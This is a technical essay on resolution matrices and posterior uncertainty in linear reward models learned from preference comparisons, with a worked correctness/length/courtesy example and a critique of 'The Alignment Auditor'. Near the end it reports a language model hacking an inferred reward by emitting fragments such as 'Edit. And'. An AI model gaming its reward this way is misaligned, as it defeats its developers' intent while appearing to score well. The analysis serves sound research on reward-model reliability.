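The vector s represents noise in the labels, and it averages to zero. If labelers prefer one response 73% of the time, for example, that choice adds 0.27u to s and the opposite choice adds −0.73u. The average is 0.73 × 0.27 − 0.27 × 0.73 = 0. The expected estimate is therefore

Rθ_true + (I − R)θ0.

If R were the identity matrix, the expected estimate would be the truth. If R were zero, it would be the prior mean.

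Atmospheric scientists use the same formula to infer temperatures or gas concentrations from satellite measurements. *A retrieval strategy for interactive ensemble data assimilation* (2010) takes it from Rodgers's 2000 textbook, where R is called the "averaging kernel". Before comparing an estimate with a simulated atmosphere, the paper subtracts the prior's share, (I − R)θ0, from the estimate and blurs the simulation with the averaging kernel. A developer could make the same two adjustments before comparing a fitted reward with a hypothesis about what labelers value.

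Subtracting θ0 from the expected estimate leaves R(θ_true − θ0), so R describes how well the data determine the difference between the true weights and the prior mean. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) builds this split into the reward for robots by adding a learned correction to a given reward, and justifies the sum with a Gaussian prior centred on the given reward. In practice, it keeps the correction small with a bounded function instead of a squared penalty, so the formula for R would hold only approximately.

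### Correctness, length and courtesy

A constructed example has three features, correctness, length and courtesy, and λ = 2. A developer collects forty comparisons between a correct answer and an incorrect one. In each pair, the correct answer is also longer and both answers are equally courteous, so the feature difference is (1, 1, 0). For simplicity, every comparison has w = ¼, its value when the predicted reward gap is zero.

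Each comparison adds ¼ to the four entries of F that involve only correctness and length, so after forty comparisons each of those four entries is 10 and the rest are 0. This gives the following resolution matrix.

| Estimated weight | True correctness | True length | True courtesy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Length | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Courtesy | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each row of the resolution matrix shows which true weights contribute to one estimate. The estimated correctness weight is 0.45 times the true correctness weight plus 0.45 times the true length weight, so it measures a mix of correctness and length.

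Each column shows how one true weight is spread across the estimated weights. For a rater who values only correctness, with true weights (1, 0, 0), the expected estimate with θ0 = 0 is (0.45, 0.45, 0). Nearly half of the preference for correctness is estimated as a preference for length. The geophysics course notes *Resolution analysis* compare a column to a point-spread function, the pattern that a single point of light makes in an imperfect camera.

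The quadratic approximation introduces little error here. With these true weights, the correct answer should win 73% of the time. Solving the full logistic problem with exactly that proportion of wins gives weights of 0.44 instead of the approximation's 0.45.

The developer now adds four comparisons in which the correct answer is the shorter one, so that the features differ by (1, −1, 0).

| Estimated weight | True correctness | True length | True courtesy |
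|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Length | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Courtesy | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The same rater now produces an estimate of (0.70, 0.20, 0). Four comparisons that separate the two features improve the estimate far more than four more of the original kind would.

In these tables, each row of R contains the same numbers as the matching column because the penalty is the same for every weight, which makes R symmetric. When the penalties differ, rows and columns can differ sharply. Suppose the developer returns to the original forty comparisons and, to discourage a bias towards long answers, sets a penalty of 20 on the length weight and 2 on the correctness weight. The matrix becomes the following.

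| Estimated weight | True correctness | True length |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Length | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The length column is now (0.77, 0.08), so a labeler who cares only about length produces a model that appears to reward correctness. The penalty shrinks the length weight but doesn't remove the labelers' preference for length. Most of that preference moves to the correctness weight, because the two features always vary together in these comparisons.

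### The courtesy weight

Suppose the prior mean for courtesy is 0.8, perhaps because the developer started from an older reward model that favoured polite answers. The courtesy row of R is zero, so I − R leaves the prior value unchanged and the fitted weight is 0.8. The comparisons contribute nothing to this weight, so it would be the same whether the rater loved or disliked courtesy. Subtracting (I − R)θ0 from the fit, as the satellite researchers do, leaves a courtesy weight of zero.

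*A brief look at resolution analysis*, a set of UC San Diego course notes, warns of the same problem in seismology. Researchers usually start from an existing Earth model and look for the smallest or smoothest change that fits the data. The final model can therefore keep features of the starting model that the data do not require.

A wrong prior mean for one weight can also shift other weights. With all forty-four comparisons and a prior mean of 0.5 for length, the prior adds 0.15 to the expected length weight and subtracts 0.10 from the expected correctness weight. The forty original comparisons determine the sum of the two weights fairly well, so when the prior raises one, it lowers the other.

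Common error measures can miss all of this. *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (2025) measures the error of a learned reward with a "data-induced semi-norm", which weights errors in each direction by how much the compared responses differ in that direction. In the example, an error of 5 in the courtesy weight adds nothing to this measure. A theorem showing that the semi-norm is small therefore guarantees accurate predictions for comparisons like those in the dataset, but not an accurate courtesy weight.

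### Eigenvalues and the trace

F has three eigenvectors, directions that it stretches without turning. With all forty-four comparisons they are (1, 1, 0), (1, −1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the stretching factors, or eigenvalues, are 20, 2 and 0. R has the same eigenvectors. If f is an eigenvalue of F, the corresponding eigenvalue of R is

f/(f + λ),

which gives 0.91, 0.50 and 0. Along each eigenvector this number is the share of the expected estimate that comes from the true weights, while the remaining share comes from the prior mean. The shares are equal when f = λ.

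In the formality example, the data information was at most 0.062. With λ = 2, the formula gives a resolution of at most 0.062/2.062, or 3%, for the formality weight, so the estimate retains at least 97% of the prior mean.

The trace of R, the sum of its diagonal entries, equals the sum of its eigenvalues. It estimates how many independent directions the data determine, counting partly determined ones as fractions. The trace was 0.91 with forty comparisons and is 1.41 with forty-four, out of a possible 3.

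Atmospheric scientists routinely report the trace as "degrees of freedom for signal". *Laboratory study of mineral dust optical properties* (2026), for instance, gives a value of 8.07 for nine parameters that describe the sizes of dust particles. Most of the diagonal entries are close to 1, but the entry for the average diameter of a group of coarse particles is much lower. The paper also plots the diagonal, because the weak parameter can't be identified from the trace alone.

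Both the trace and the diagonal depend on the units of the features. If the developer measures length in units half as large, the original forty pairs differ by (1, 2, 0). With λ still at 2, the diagonal entry for correctness falls from 0.45 to 0.19 and the entry for length rises from 0.45 to 0.77. The comparisons are the same, but the prior has changed, because a weight of 1 on the new length feature represents twice as strong a preference as before and incurs the same penalty. A resolution figure therefore means little without a description of how the developer scaled the features.

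The formula for R requires the λ for a summed loss, not an averaged one. *RewardUQ* uses λ with an averaged loss in one equation and adds the same λ to a summed F in another. In the earlier example, a coefficient of 0.001 corresponded to λ = 62. A direction with f = 62 then has a resolution of 0.50, but putting 0.001 into the formula would give 0.99998.

*RewardUQ* also follows earlier work in leaving out the weights w, which avoids recomputing the whole matrix whenever the model changes. This is equivalent to setting w = 1, although w never exceeds ¼. In the example, leaving out the weights would raise the resolution of (1, −1, 0) from 0.50 to 0.80. Multiplying λ by 4 fully corrects the error when all the predicted gaps are zero, but only partly otherwise.

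### The resolution of a contrast

A developer usually cares about the reward gap between two kinds of response more than about individual weights. If δ is the difference between their features, the contrast, then its resolution is

δᵀRδ / δᵀδ.

The denominator removes the effect of the contrast's length, so the result always lies between 0 and 1. With all forty-four comparisons, the values are as follows.

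| Contrast δ | What it compares | Resolution |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | Correct and long with incorrect and short | 0.91 |
| (1, 0, 0) | Correct with incorrect, same length | 0.70 |
| (1, −1, 0) | Correct and short with incorrect and long | 0.50 |
| (1, 0, 1) | Correct and courteous with incorrect and curt | 0.35 |
| (0, 0, 1) | Courteous with curt | 0 |

The value for (1, 0, 1) averages the 0.70 for correctness and the 0 for courtesy. If the true weights are (1, 0, 0) and the prior mean for courtesy is 0.8, the true reward gap is 1, but the expected estimate is 0.70 + 0.80 = 1.50, more than half of which comes from the prior. The model would predict that the better answer wins 82% of the time, but the true figure is 73%.

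The whole vector Rδ shows which other preferences leak into a contrast's estimate, which the contrast's resolution alone does not. For δ = (1, 0, 0), Rδ is (0.70, 0.20, 0), so 20% of any true preference for length appears as a preference for correctness. A single number describes the estimate completely only when δ is an eigenvector of R, as in three of the five rows.

### Resolution against variance

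Lowering λ brings R closer to the identity matrix but also makes the estimate more sensitive to random variation in the labels. The noise term in the derivation, (F + λI)⁻¹s, has variance f/(f + λ)² along a unit eigenvector. In the table below, "scatter" is the standard deviation of the estimated reward gap across repeated labelings of the same pairs, each by new labelers from the same population.

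| λ | (1, 1, 0): resolution | (1, 1, 0): scatter | (1, −1, 0): resolution | (1, −1, 0): scatter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.99 | 0.31 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The penalty shrinks an estimate and its scatter by the same factor. The two columns are identical for (1, −1, 0) because four comparisons without a penalty happen to give a scatter of 1.

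Whether the penalty reduces the total error depends on how far the prior mean is from the truth. Without the penalty, the typical error in the gap for (1, −1, 0) is 1. With a prior mean of zero and λ = 2, it falls to 0.71 if the true gap is 1, because the estimate is too low by 0.5 on average and has a scatter of 0.5. If the true gap is 3, the estimate is too low by 1.5 on average and the typical error rises to 1.58. The two methods have the same typical error when the true gap is about 1.7.

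With so few comparisons, the figures for λ = 0 are only a rough guide. If the true gap is zero, all four labels agree one time in eight, and when they do, the unpenalized estimate is infinite. The quadratic approximation works better with a penalty. When all four labels agree and λ = 2, it gives a gap of 1.00, compared with 1.04 from the exact fit.

Low scatter can come from the prior rather than from good evidence. With λ = 20, repeated labeling would change the gap for (1, −1, 0) by only about 0.09, because the estimate retains 91% of the prior mean. In the extreme case, the courtesy weight has a resolution of zero and would come out at 0.8 every time.

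### Designing the average first

In a penalized fit, the developer chooses λ and then uses R to see what each estimate averages over. In Backus and Gilbert's method, the analyst first decides which average to estimate, then looks for the combination of measurements that comes closest to it.

UC San Diego describes the procedure for a property of the Earth that varies with depth. Each measurement depends on the property through a known sensitivity curve. The analyst multiplies each measurement by a chosen number and adds the results to get an estimate. The estimate's sensitivity curve is the same weighted sum of the individual curves. The analyst chooses multipliers that concentrate this curve around a target depth, and requires the area under it to be 1 so that the estimate is a proper average. A width called the spread measures how concentrated the curve is. The analyst minimizes a weighted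 sum of the spread and the estimate's variance, and can adjust the weighting until the error reaches an acceptable level, such as 0.5%.

In the reward example, when the reward gap is near zero, the logistic function is close to ½ plus a quarter of the gap. So if we record +2 when a labeler chooses the correct answer and −2 otherwise, the recorded number has a mean close to the true gap and a variance of about 4. The average over the forty original pairs estimates correctness plus length, with a variance of 4/40 = 0.1. The average over the four additional pairs estimates correctness minus length, with a variance of 4/4 = 1. Mixing the two averages in different proportions gives estimates of different combinations of correctness and length.

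| Share given to the forty pairs | Share given to the four pairs | What the mixture estimates | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | Correctness + length | 0.32 |
| 75% | 25% | Correctness + 0.5 × length | 0.34 |
| 50% | 50% | Correctness alone | 0.52 |

Isolating correctness reduces precision because half of the result then depends on only four labels. Lamont-Doherty Earth Observatory's *Backus-Gilbert Generalized Inverse and the Trade Off of Resolution and Variance* explains that this trade-off arises in general because a narrow average depends on fewer data than a broad one.

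Every mixture in the table includes the full correctness weight, but the penalized fit with λ = 2 estimates 0.70 × correctness + 0.20 × length. It therefore understates the preference for correctness even when length has no effect on the labelers. *Toward seeing the Earth's interior through unbiased tomographic lenses* (2017) similarly shows that damped fits in Earth models can make anomalies too weak or too strong where few rays pass. In one global model, anomalies are too strong beneath isolated seismic stations such as those on Hawaii, which raises doubts about a slow region that researchers had interpreted as the hotspot under the islands. The paper recommends a Backus–Gilbert method because it forces every estimate to be a true average.

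The original method's use of narrow averages does not transfer to rewards, because it relies on a measurable distance between depths and there is no natural distance between correctness and courtesy. The approach in Masters and Gubbins (2003) is more suitable, because isolating correctness from length is the same kind of problem as the one they studied. They wanted to find out what can be learned about the Earth's density from its vibration frequencies, so they looked for multipliers that concentrate the sensitivity to density at one depth and keep the sensitivity to seismic wave speeds as close to zero as possible.

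The method gives no answer for courtesy, because no combination of the forty-four comparisons depends on it. Backus (1988) states in *Confidence Set Inference with a Prior Quadratic Bound* that, in linear problems, the data alone can limit a property only if it is a linear combination of the quantities measured. Otherwise its possible values are unbounded, and limiting them requires outside information, such as a bound on the size of the unknown.

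*Bridging the gap between SOLA and deterministic linear inferences* (Mag, Zaroli and Koelemeijer, 2025) compares two methods. SOLA gives a single value for an average that only approximates the target, along with the exact weights in that average. The other method keeps the target and calculates a range of possible values from an upper limit on the overall size of the unknown. If we knew only that no weight in the reward model could exceed 3 in size, the second method would give a courtesy weight between −3 and 3, while a penalized fit would give 0.8. Mag and colleagues argue that an analyst who cannot justify a limit tight enough to be useful should not penalize the size of the solution either, because the penalty is the stronger assumption.

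Backus also objects to replacing a limit with a probability distribution, such as a Gaussian prior, because this adds information the limit did not contain. His proof concerns unknowns with infinitely many dimensions, but the effect already appears with 4,096 weights. A limit on the sum of the squared weights allows any value from zero up to the limit. Under a Gaussian prior with mean zero and equal variances, the standard deviation of that sum is only about 2% of its average, so the prior gives almost no probability to much smaller sums.

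The two traditions are closer in their mathematics than their philosophies suggest. *Bayesian Approach to Inverse Problems* (2021), written for particle physicists, finds that the centre of a Bayesian solution reduces to the Backus–Gilbert estimate when the prior is white noise, which treats the unknown's values at different points as independent. *Bayesian interpretation of Backus-Gilbert methods* (2023) proves a related result for a modified Backus–Gilbert method. The remaining dispute is mainly about how to interpret the answer.

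### Computing R before anyone labels the data

F depends on which responses the labelers will compare, but not directly on which ones they choose, because reversing a choice changes the sign of u and leaves u·uᵀ the same. A developer who has generated the responses, fixed the features and chosen λ can therefore calculate R before paying for any labels.

Physical scientists have long used this property to plan measurements. *Applications of the Backus-Gilbert method to linear and some non linear equations* (2020) calls it a great advantage that the reconstruction formula does not depend on the measured values. In *Source Reconstruction as an Inverse Problem*, Gray and Coleman apply the Backus-Gilbert method to events in which a passing object's gravity magnifies a distant star. They calculate the trade-off between resolution and stability for different observing schedules and show that clustering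 observations at the most informative moments improves the result.

In the running example, suppose the developer has planned the forty original comparisons and can add four more. Four more of the same kind would raise the trace by only 0.01. Four pairs that differ by (0, 0, 1), in courtesy alone, would raise it by 0.33, and four that differ by (1, −1, 0) would raise it by 0.50. The last increase is the largest partly because (1, −1, 0) is a longer vector. If the developer will use the reward model to choose between courteous and curt answers, the courtesy pairs are still better, because without them the resolution of that contrast is zero.

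The same arithmetic gives the number of comparisons needed to reach a target resolution. For a resolution of 0.9 with λ = 2, the data information f along an eigenvector must be 18. Each comparison that differs by (0, 0, 1) contributes ¼, so courtesy needs 72 comparisons. The contrast (1, −1, 0) needs 36, because each of those comparisons contributes ½.

Published work on language models already uses F to choose comparisons, although for a different purpose. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) treats the last layer of a reward model as a linear Bradley–Terry model and scores sets of candidate pairs by the determinant of F, the product of its eigenvalues. A larger determinant means less overall uncertainty about the weights. In the example, the determinant is zero for every plan that omits courtesy.

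The calculation before labeling is only approximate because w depends on the reward gaps, which nobody knows yet. The same problem arises throughout the design of paired comparisons. *The semi-algebraic geometry of saturated optimal designs for the Bradley-Terry model* (2019) calls its designs "locally" optimal because the best choice of pairs depends on the parameters the experiment is meant to estimate.

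For fixed features and a fixed λ, setting w = ¼ everywhere gives an upper limit on the resolution of any contrast, because ¼ is the largest value w can take and adding information to F never lowers resolution. If labelers turn out to prefer the correct answer 95% of the time, w falls to 0.0475 and the resolution of (1, 1, 0) from the forty original pairs drops from 0.91 to 0.66. *Reviving The Classics* compares such lopsided pairs to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which shows little about the ability of either.

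Even the corrected figure is approximate when gaps are this large. A 95% preference implies a true gap of 2.94, and an exact penalized fit to labels in that proportion gives about 2.16, or 73% of the true gap. R is 0.66 if w is evaluated at the true gap and 0.79 if it is evaluated at the fitted gap. Menke notes that in a nonlinear problem the resolution matrix applies only near one solution and can be very different for another solution far away.

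Labels can also affect R through the developer's later decisions. If the developer tunes λ to improve accuracy on held-out comparisons, λ is unknown until the labels are collected, so a plan should include R for several plausible values of λ. If training changes the network's internal representation as well as its head, the features z change, and the differences u used in the plan no longer determine the fit.

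## What posterior uncertainty adds and what it leaves out

A Bayesian analysis returns a probability distribution over rewards, the posterior, instead of one fitted reward. In the three-feature example, no comparison involved courtesy, so the courtesy weight had zero scatter across repeated labelings. The posterior for that weight is wide, which correctly shows that the weight is uncertain. However, all of that width comes from the prior, and the posterior alone does not show this.

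### A distribution over rewards

Ramachandran and Amir (2007) brought the idea to reward learning in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They argued that an agent's behaviour usually contains too little information to identify one reward. In their example, an agent's preferred action leads at random to one of three states, and a high reward in any of them would explain the choice.

Ramachandran and Amir assume that an agent in state s takes action a with probability proportional to exp(αQ*(s, a)). Q* is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes a and acts optimally afterwards, and α represents confidence in the agent's ability to choose well. The product of these probabilities over all observed actions is the likelihood of the behaviour. Multiplying this likelihood by a prior over rewards gives the posterior, up to a constant. The posterior has no simple formula,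 so they sample from it with a random walk through the space of rewards.

"Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning" matches the prior to the problem. A uniform prior suits an analyst who knows only the largest possible reward. A Gaussian or Laplacian prior suits tasks in which most states have negligible rewards. For adventure games, the paper uses a prior that links the rewards of similar states.

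When the data are comparisons between responses, Bradley–Terry probabilities replace the action probabilities, and the posterior peaks at the ordinary penalized fit. Its shape around that peak is the new information.

Policy training often doesn't use the posterior's shape. Ramachandran and Amir prove that, in a fixed environment, the policy that is optimal for the posterior mean reward has the smallest expected loss. The same is true of a language model trained under a KL penalty, because the training objective is linear in the reward. The posterior mean for courtesy is still the prior value of 0.8, so the language model learns to be courteous just as it would with an ordinary reward model. The posterior's width affects the outcome only if the developer acts on it, for example by collecting more comparisons where it is large or by penalizing responses whose reward is uncertain.

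### Posterior covariance and the resolution matrix

Near its minimum, the penalized loss is almost quadratic, with curvature F + λI. A Gaussian with the same curvature has covariance (F + λI)⁻¹. Since I − R = λ(F + λI)⁻¹,

posterior covariance = (I − R)/λ.

The prior covariance is I/λ, so the posterior covariance is the prior covariance multiplied by I − R. *Probabilistic Inversions for Time-Distance Helioseismology* (Jackiewicz, 2020) gives the same relation for inferring flows inside the Sun from surface waves. It states the relation for a very broad prior, but the algebra holds for any Gaussian prior if the prior's precision matrix replaces λI in R.

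With λ = 2, every weight in the three-feature example has a prior variance of 0.5. The table below shows the posterior variances after the forty original comparisons, in which the correct answer is always the longer one. Each direction has length 1 so that the rows are comparable.

| Direction | Resolution | Posterior variance | Posterior as a share of prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness and length rising together, (1, 1, 0) | 0.91 | 0.045 | 9% |
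| Correctness alone, (1, 0, 0) | 0.45 | 0.27 | 55% |
| Correctness against length, (1, −1, 0) | 0 | 0.50 | 100% |
| Courtesy, (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0.50 | 100% |

In every row, as for any contrast, the resolution and the remaining share of the prior variance add up to 1. Posterior contraction, measured as the proportional fall in variance, is therefore the same as the contrast's resolution.

The Gaussian is only an approximation when the data are choices, but the last two rows don't depend on that approximation. Moving the weights along a null-space direction changes no choice probability, so the likelihood is constant along it. If the prior treats that direction as independent of the others, as this one does, the posterior along it is exactly the prior.

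The posterior variance also has a simple relation to scatter. Along an eigenvector of F with eigenvalue f,

1/(f + λ) = f/(f + λ)² + λ/(f + λ)².

The first term on the right is the variance across repeated labelings. The second is the average squared error from pulling the estimate towards θ0, assuming that the true weights are drawn from the prior. For courtesy, the first term is 0 and the second is 0.5. The posterior includes the error that the variance across repeated labelings leaves out, but the accuracy of the size it assigns to that error depends on the prior.

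A narrow posterior can therefore be uninformative. If the developer sets λ = 200, the standard deviation of the courtesy weight is 0.07 both before and after the data are used. Menke (2018), in *Backus-Gilbert Resolution Computed from Ensembles*, proposes keeping the directions in which a set of solutions has a variance below a fixed threshold. A threshold of 0.01 would keep courtesy, whose variance is 0.005, although no comparison in the data involved it. Comparing each posterior variance with the prior variance avoids this mistake.

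### Ranking directions by what the data add

A reward model with thousands of weights has too many directions to check one by one. Spantini, Solonen and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal low-rank approximations of Bayesian linear inverse problems*, show how to find those in which the variance falls most relative to the prior. If H is the data information and P is the prior precision matrix, they solve

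Hv = δ²Pv

for vectors v and numbers δ². Each solution has a matching direction in which the posterior variance is 1/(1 + δ²) times the prior variance. The proportional reduction is δ²/(1 + δ²). For the linear reward model, H is F and P is λI, so δ² is f/λ and the reduction is f/(f + λ), the eigenvalue of R.

Ranking by absolute reduction can give a very different order. Suppose the data lower one weight's variance from 100 to 90 and another's from 0.01 to 0.001. The absolute reduction is far larger for the first weight, but the data removed only 10% of its variance, compared with 90% of the second's. Spantini and colleagues prefer the relative measure partly because a prior may be too narrow in a direction where the data are informative, and an absolute ranking could then overlook that direction.

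The relative measure also does not depend on the features' units if the developer converts the prior along with the features. Measuring length in units half as large halves the length weight, so the weight's prior variance should fall from 0.5 to 0.125. The largest δ² then stays at 10. The earlier resolution figures changed with the units only because λ stayed at 2.

Cui, Martin and colleagues (2014), in *Likelihood-informed dimension reduction for nonlinear inverse problems*, call the space spanned by the high-ranking directions the likelihood-informed subspace. The data and the prior have equal influence at δ² = 1. Cui and colleagues typically set the cutoff for δ² below 1 to keep directions in which the data still matter. They then approximate the posterior using a distribution learned from the data inside the subspace and the prior outside it. This reduces computation because they need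 to sample only inside the subspace.

In the three-feature example, the forty original comparisons give δ² values of 10, 0 and 0, so the subspace has one dimension. Adding the four comparisons in which the correct answer is shorter changes the values to 10, 1 and 0. The direction (1, −1, 0) now has a δ² of 1, which is the balance point, so a cutoff below 1 includes it.

In a nonlinear problem, the information in the data depends on the values of the unknowns, so Cui and colleagues average it over posterior samples before ranking the directions. A reward model needs similar treatment because w depends on the reward gap. Cui and colleagues use groundwater flow and atmospheric measurements as examples, so applying the method to preference data would be an extension.

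If the prior correlates different weights, contraction can also occur in a weight that the comparisons don't involve. Suppose the developer believes that labelers who value correct, long answers also value courtesy, and gives the two a prior correlation of 0.8. The forty comparisons then reduce the courtesy weight's variance from 0.50 to 0.21, though none of them involves courtesy. This reduction comes from combining the information about correctness and length in the data with the assumed correlation. The likelihood-informed subspace still has only one dimension, because its dimension can't exceed the rank of F under any prior.

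### What independent weights leave out

Computing a full posterior covariance for a large network takes a lot of computation, so developers often use variational inference instead. This method chooses, from a simpler family of distributions, the one with the smallest KL divergence to the posterior. The mean-field version assumes that the weights are independent, so it has one variance per weight and no covariances.

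For a Gaussian posterior, the best mean-field variance of a weight is 1 divided by its diagonal entry in F + λI. This is the variance the weight would have if the developer already knew all the other weights. With the forty original comparisons, the entries for correctness and length are both 12, so each weight gets a variance of 1/12, or 0.083, while its true variance is 0.27.

The error is larger for the contrast between correctness and length. The true posterior variance along (1, −1, 0) is 0.50, unchanged from the prior. The mean-field variance is again 0.083, an apparent reduction of 83%, even though the comparisons contain no information about this direction. For the reward gap between a short correct answer and a long incorrect one, the standard deviation is 1.0 under the true posterior and 0.41 under the approximation. The approximation overstates the variance along (1, 1, 0), giving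 0.083 instead of 0.045.

More data of the same kind make the mean-field approximation understate the uncertainty even more. With 4,000 comparisons in which the correct answer is always longer, the mean-field variance falls to 0.001, while the true variance remains 0.25 for the correctness weight and 0.50 along (1, −1, 0).

A related problem arises when a model gives each text its own uncertainty. Cai, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment*, train a network to output a mean and a standard deviation for the reward at each point in a text. Separate standard deviations do not determine the uncertainty of the reward gap between two texts, which also depends on how their errors are correlated. If two responses to one prompt each have a variance of 1 solely because the prompt's constant is unknown, the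 gap between their rewards has zero variance, but treating them as independent would give it a variance of 2.

### The Alignment Auditor

*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct use of posterior contraction on language models. The paper aims to infer the reward a language model has learned to pursue and to test whether the inferred reward can be trusted.

The main experiments concern toxic text. Bou and colleagues start with a baseline language model and train a copy, the "expert", by reinforcement learning to produce text that a toxicity classifier scores as harmless. Both models continue the same prompts for about 20 tokens. In each pair, the expert's continuation counts as preferred, so the experiment needs no human labels. The comparisons reflect every difference between the two models, including any side effects of the expert's training.

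The inferred reward is a linear function of the language model's internal states, which are averaged over the text, standardized and then frozen. The prior is a Gaussian with mean zero and the same variance for every weight, and the posterior is a mean-field Gaussian. Bou and colleagues divide the pairs into five equal rounds and use the posterior from each round as the prior for the next.

The paper measures posterior contraction by the log-determinant of the posterior covariance. For a mean-field posterior, this is the sum of the logarithms of the weights' variances, so halving one variance lowers it by 0.69. For Llama-3.2-1B, the log-determinant falls in every round, while predictions improve and estimated epistemic uncertainty declines. The paper also compares the five-round procedure with a single round.

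| Measure (Llama-3.2-1B, toxicity) | Single round | Five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on pairs | 76.0% | 75.2% |
| Calibration error on pairs | 0.045 | 0.043 |
| Calibration error on single texts | 0.102 | 0.094 |
| Epistemic uncertainty on single texts | 0.127 | 0.068 |
| Log-determinant | −196 | −897 |

The calibration error is the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome, coded as 0 or 1. Each prediction that favours the wrong response has a squared error of at least 0.25, so an error rate of 24.8% implies a Brier score of at least 0.062, but the paper reports 0.053. Bou and colleagues rescale their probabilities before measuring calibration, so the score and the accuracy may describe different predictions.

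To test whether the posterior reveals reliance on shortcuts, they add irrelevant keywords to some prompts and try to detect the resulting outputs. They measure detection by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen output from a prompt with added keywords gets a higher score than a randomly chosen output from a prompt without them, so 0.5 is chance. Using the variance of the inferred reward as the score gives an AUC of 0.86 to 0.88, compared with about 0.63 to 0.70 for the posterior mean reward and 0.55 to 0.58 for the toxicity classifier.

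The posterior variance clearly helps to detect unusual inputs, but this result does not show how much the preference comparisons contributed. Under the prior alone, the variance of a text's reward is proportional to the squared length of its feature vector. Because the features are standardized, that length measures how far the text is from typical training text. Bou and colleagues find a correlation of 0.989 between the posterior variance of the reward and a measure of distance from the training data. They do not report the prior variance as a baseline, although it requires no preference data. Only an improvement over that baseline would show that the comparisons made the detector better.

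The last test uses the posterior mean as the reward for training the baseline model. With the mean from the fifth round, the model's toxicity falls at a rate comparable to that under the original classifier. With the mean from the first round, the model hacks the reward, avoiding toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And". From the second round onwards, its text is fluent and on topic.

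### Does contraction show identifiability?

Bou and colleagues interpret the fall from −196 to −897 as evidence that sequential updating "effectively eliminate[s] non-identifiability". Splitting the data cannot have this effect under exact Bayesian updating, because the posterior is the prior multiplied by the likelihood of every comparison, and the order and grouping of the multiplications do not affect the result.

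The mean-field approximation can break this rule, but not in a way that easily explains the difference. At the optimum, each weight's new precision equals its old precision plus a sum of terms proportional to w·u², averaged over the posterior. If w stays about the same, five small updates add the same total precision as one large one.

The explanation therefore depends on whether both fits used the same pairs, which the paper does not specify. It does describe the posterior after the first round as an example of single-round inference, and that posterior used only a fifth of the pairs. A rough calculation supports the idea that the single-round fit used fewer pairs. Llama-3.2-1B has 2,048 features. If the prior variance is 1 and all weights contract equally, a log-determinant of −196 means that the comparisons added about 0.10 to each weight's precision. Five times as much information would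 give −833, fairly close to the reported −897. The five-round fit therefore most likely contracted more because it used more data. If both fits did use every pair, the difference would have to come from the approximation or from incomplete optimization.

Contraction of the posterior between rounds is also weaker evidence than it appears. Each round adds a non-negative amount to each weight's precision, so no variance can grow at the optimum. In Bou and colleagues' model, an expansion of the posterior could therefore only mean that the optimizer had not finished, although they treat it as a sign of conflicting data. In the three-feature example, dividing the forty original comparisons into five rounds of eight gives each of the first two weights a mean-field variance of 0.25, 0.17, 0.13, 0.10 and 0.083 after successive rounds. The log-determinant falls every time, even though the comparisons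 still cannot separate correctness from length.

Conflicting labels can even produce more contraction than consistent ones. If labelers prefer the correct answer in all forty pairs, the fitted reward gap is 2.65, w is 0.062 and the true posterior variance along (1, 1, 0) is 0.14. If they split evenly, as coin flips would on average, the gap is 0, w is 0.25 and the variance is 0.045. The even split determines the gap more precisely and places it near zero. This conclusion is legitimate under the Bradley–Terry model, but contraction therefore does not indicate whether the labelers agreed or whether the model describes them well.

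A single log-determinant also does not show which directions contracted. The difference between −196 and −897 is 701, which could mean that the variance of each of the 2,048 weights fell by 29%, leaving every direction poorly determined. It could equally mean that the variance in 100 directions fell to less than a thousandth of its previous value, leaving those directions almost settled, while the other 1,948 did not change. A list of posterior-to-prior variance ratios, one per direction, would distinguish the two cases.

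The log-determinant also depends on the size of the model. The paper reports a log-determinant of −1,285 for Llama-3.1-8B on the toxicity task and interprets this as better identifiability than the −897 for Llama-3.2-1B. But the larger model has 4,096 features, so its average log-variance per weight is −0.31, compared with −0.44 for the smaller one. If the prior variance is 1 in both cases, the typical weight's variance fell by 27% in the larger model and 35% in the smaller. The helpfulness results show the same pattern, with log-determinants of −1,184 for the larger model and −778 for the smaller.

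Even these ratios come from mean-field variances, which leave out the correlations between weights. For a quadratic loss, the mean-field log-determinant is never higher than the true one, so it tends to exaggerate contraction. With the forty original comparisons, the mean-field log-determinant falls by 3.58 from its prior value, while the true one falls by 2.40. A linear reward of this size doesn't need the approximation, because a full covariance matrix for 2,048 weights has about 2.1 million distinct entries, few enough for a laptop.

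The reward-hacking result shows that the first-round mean was a poor training target and that later means were better. If the single-round fit is the first-round posterior, accuracy on pairs would not have revealed the problem, because it was slightly higher after one round than after five. But the result doesn't show whether contraction predicts reward hacking, because training used only the mean and the later means came from more pairs. Testing that would require comparing rewards fitted to equal numbers of pairs that leave different directions undetermined.

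### The dispute over priors in the null space

Where the data contribute nothing, the posterior is the prior, and statisticians disagree about whether to count it as a result. The disagreement starts with how to express partial knowledge. *Constraints versus Priors* (Stark, 2015) considers unknowns with known limits. For example, a specimen must absorb between 0% and 100% of the X-ray energy that reaches it. Frequentist methods can use such limits directly. A Bayesian analysis must also assign probabilities to the values within the limits, and this choice can substantially change both the estimate and its stated uncertainty.

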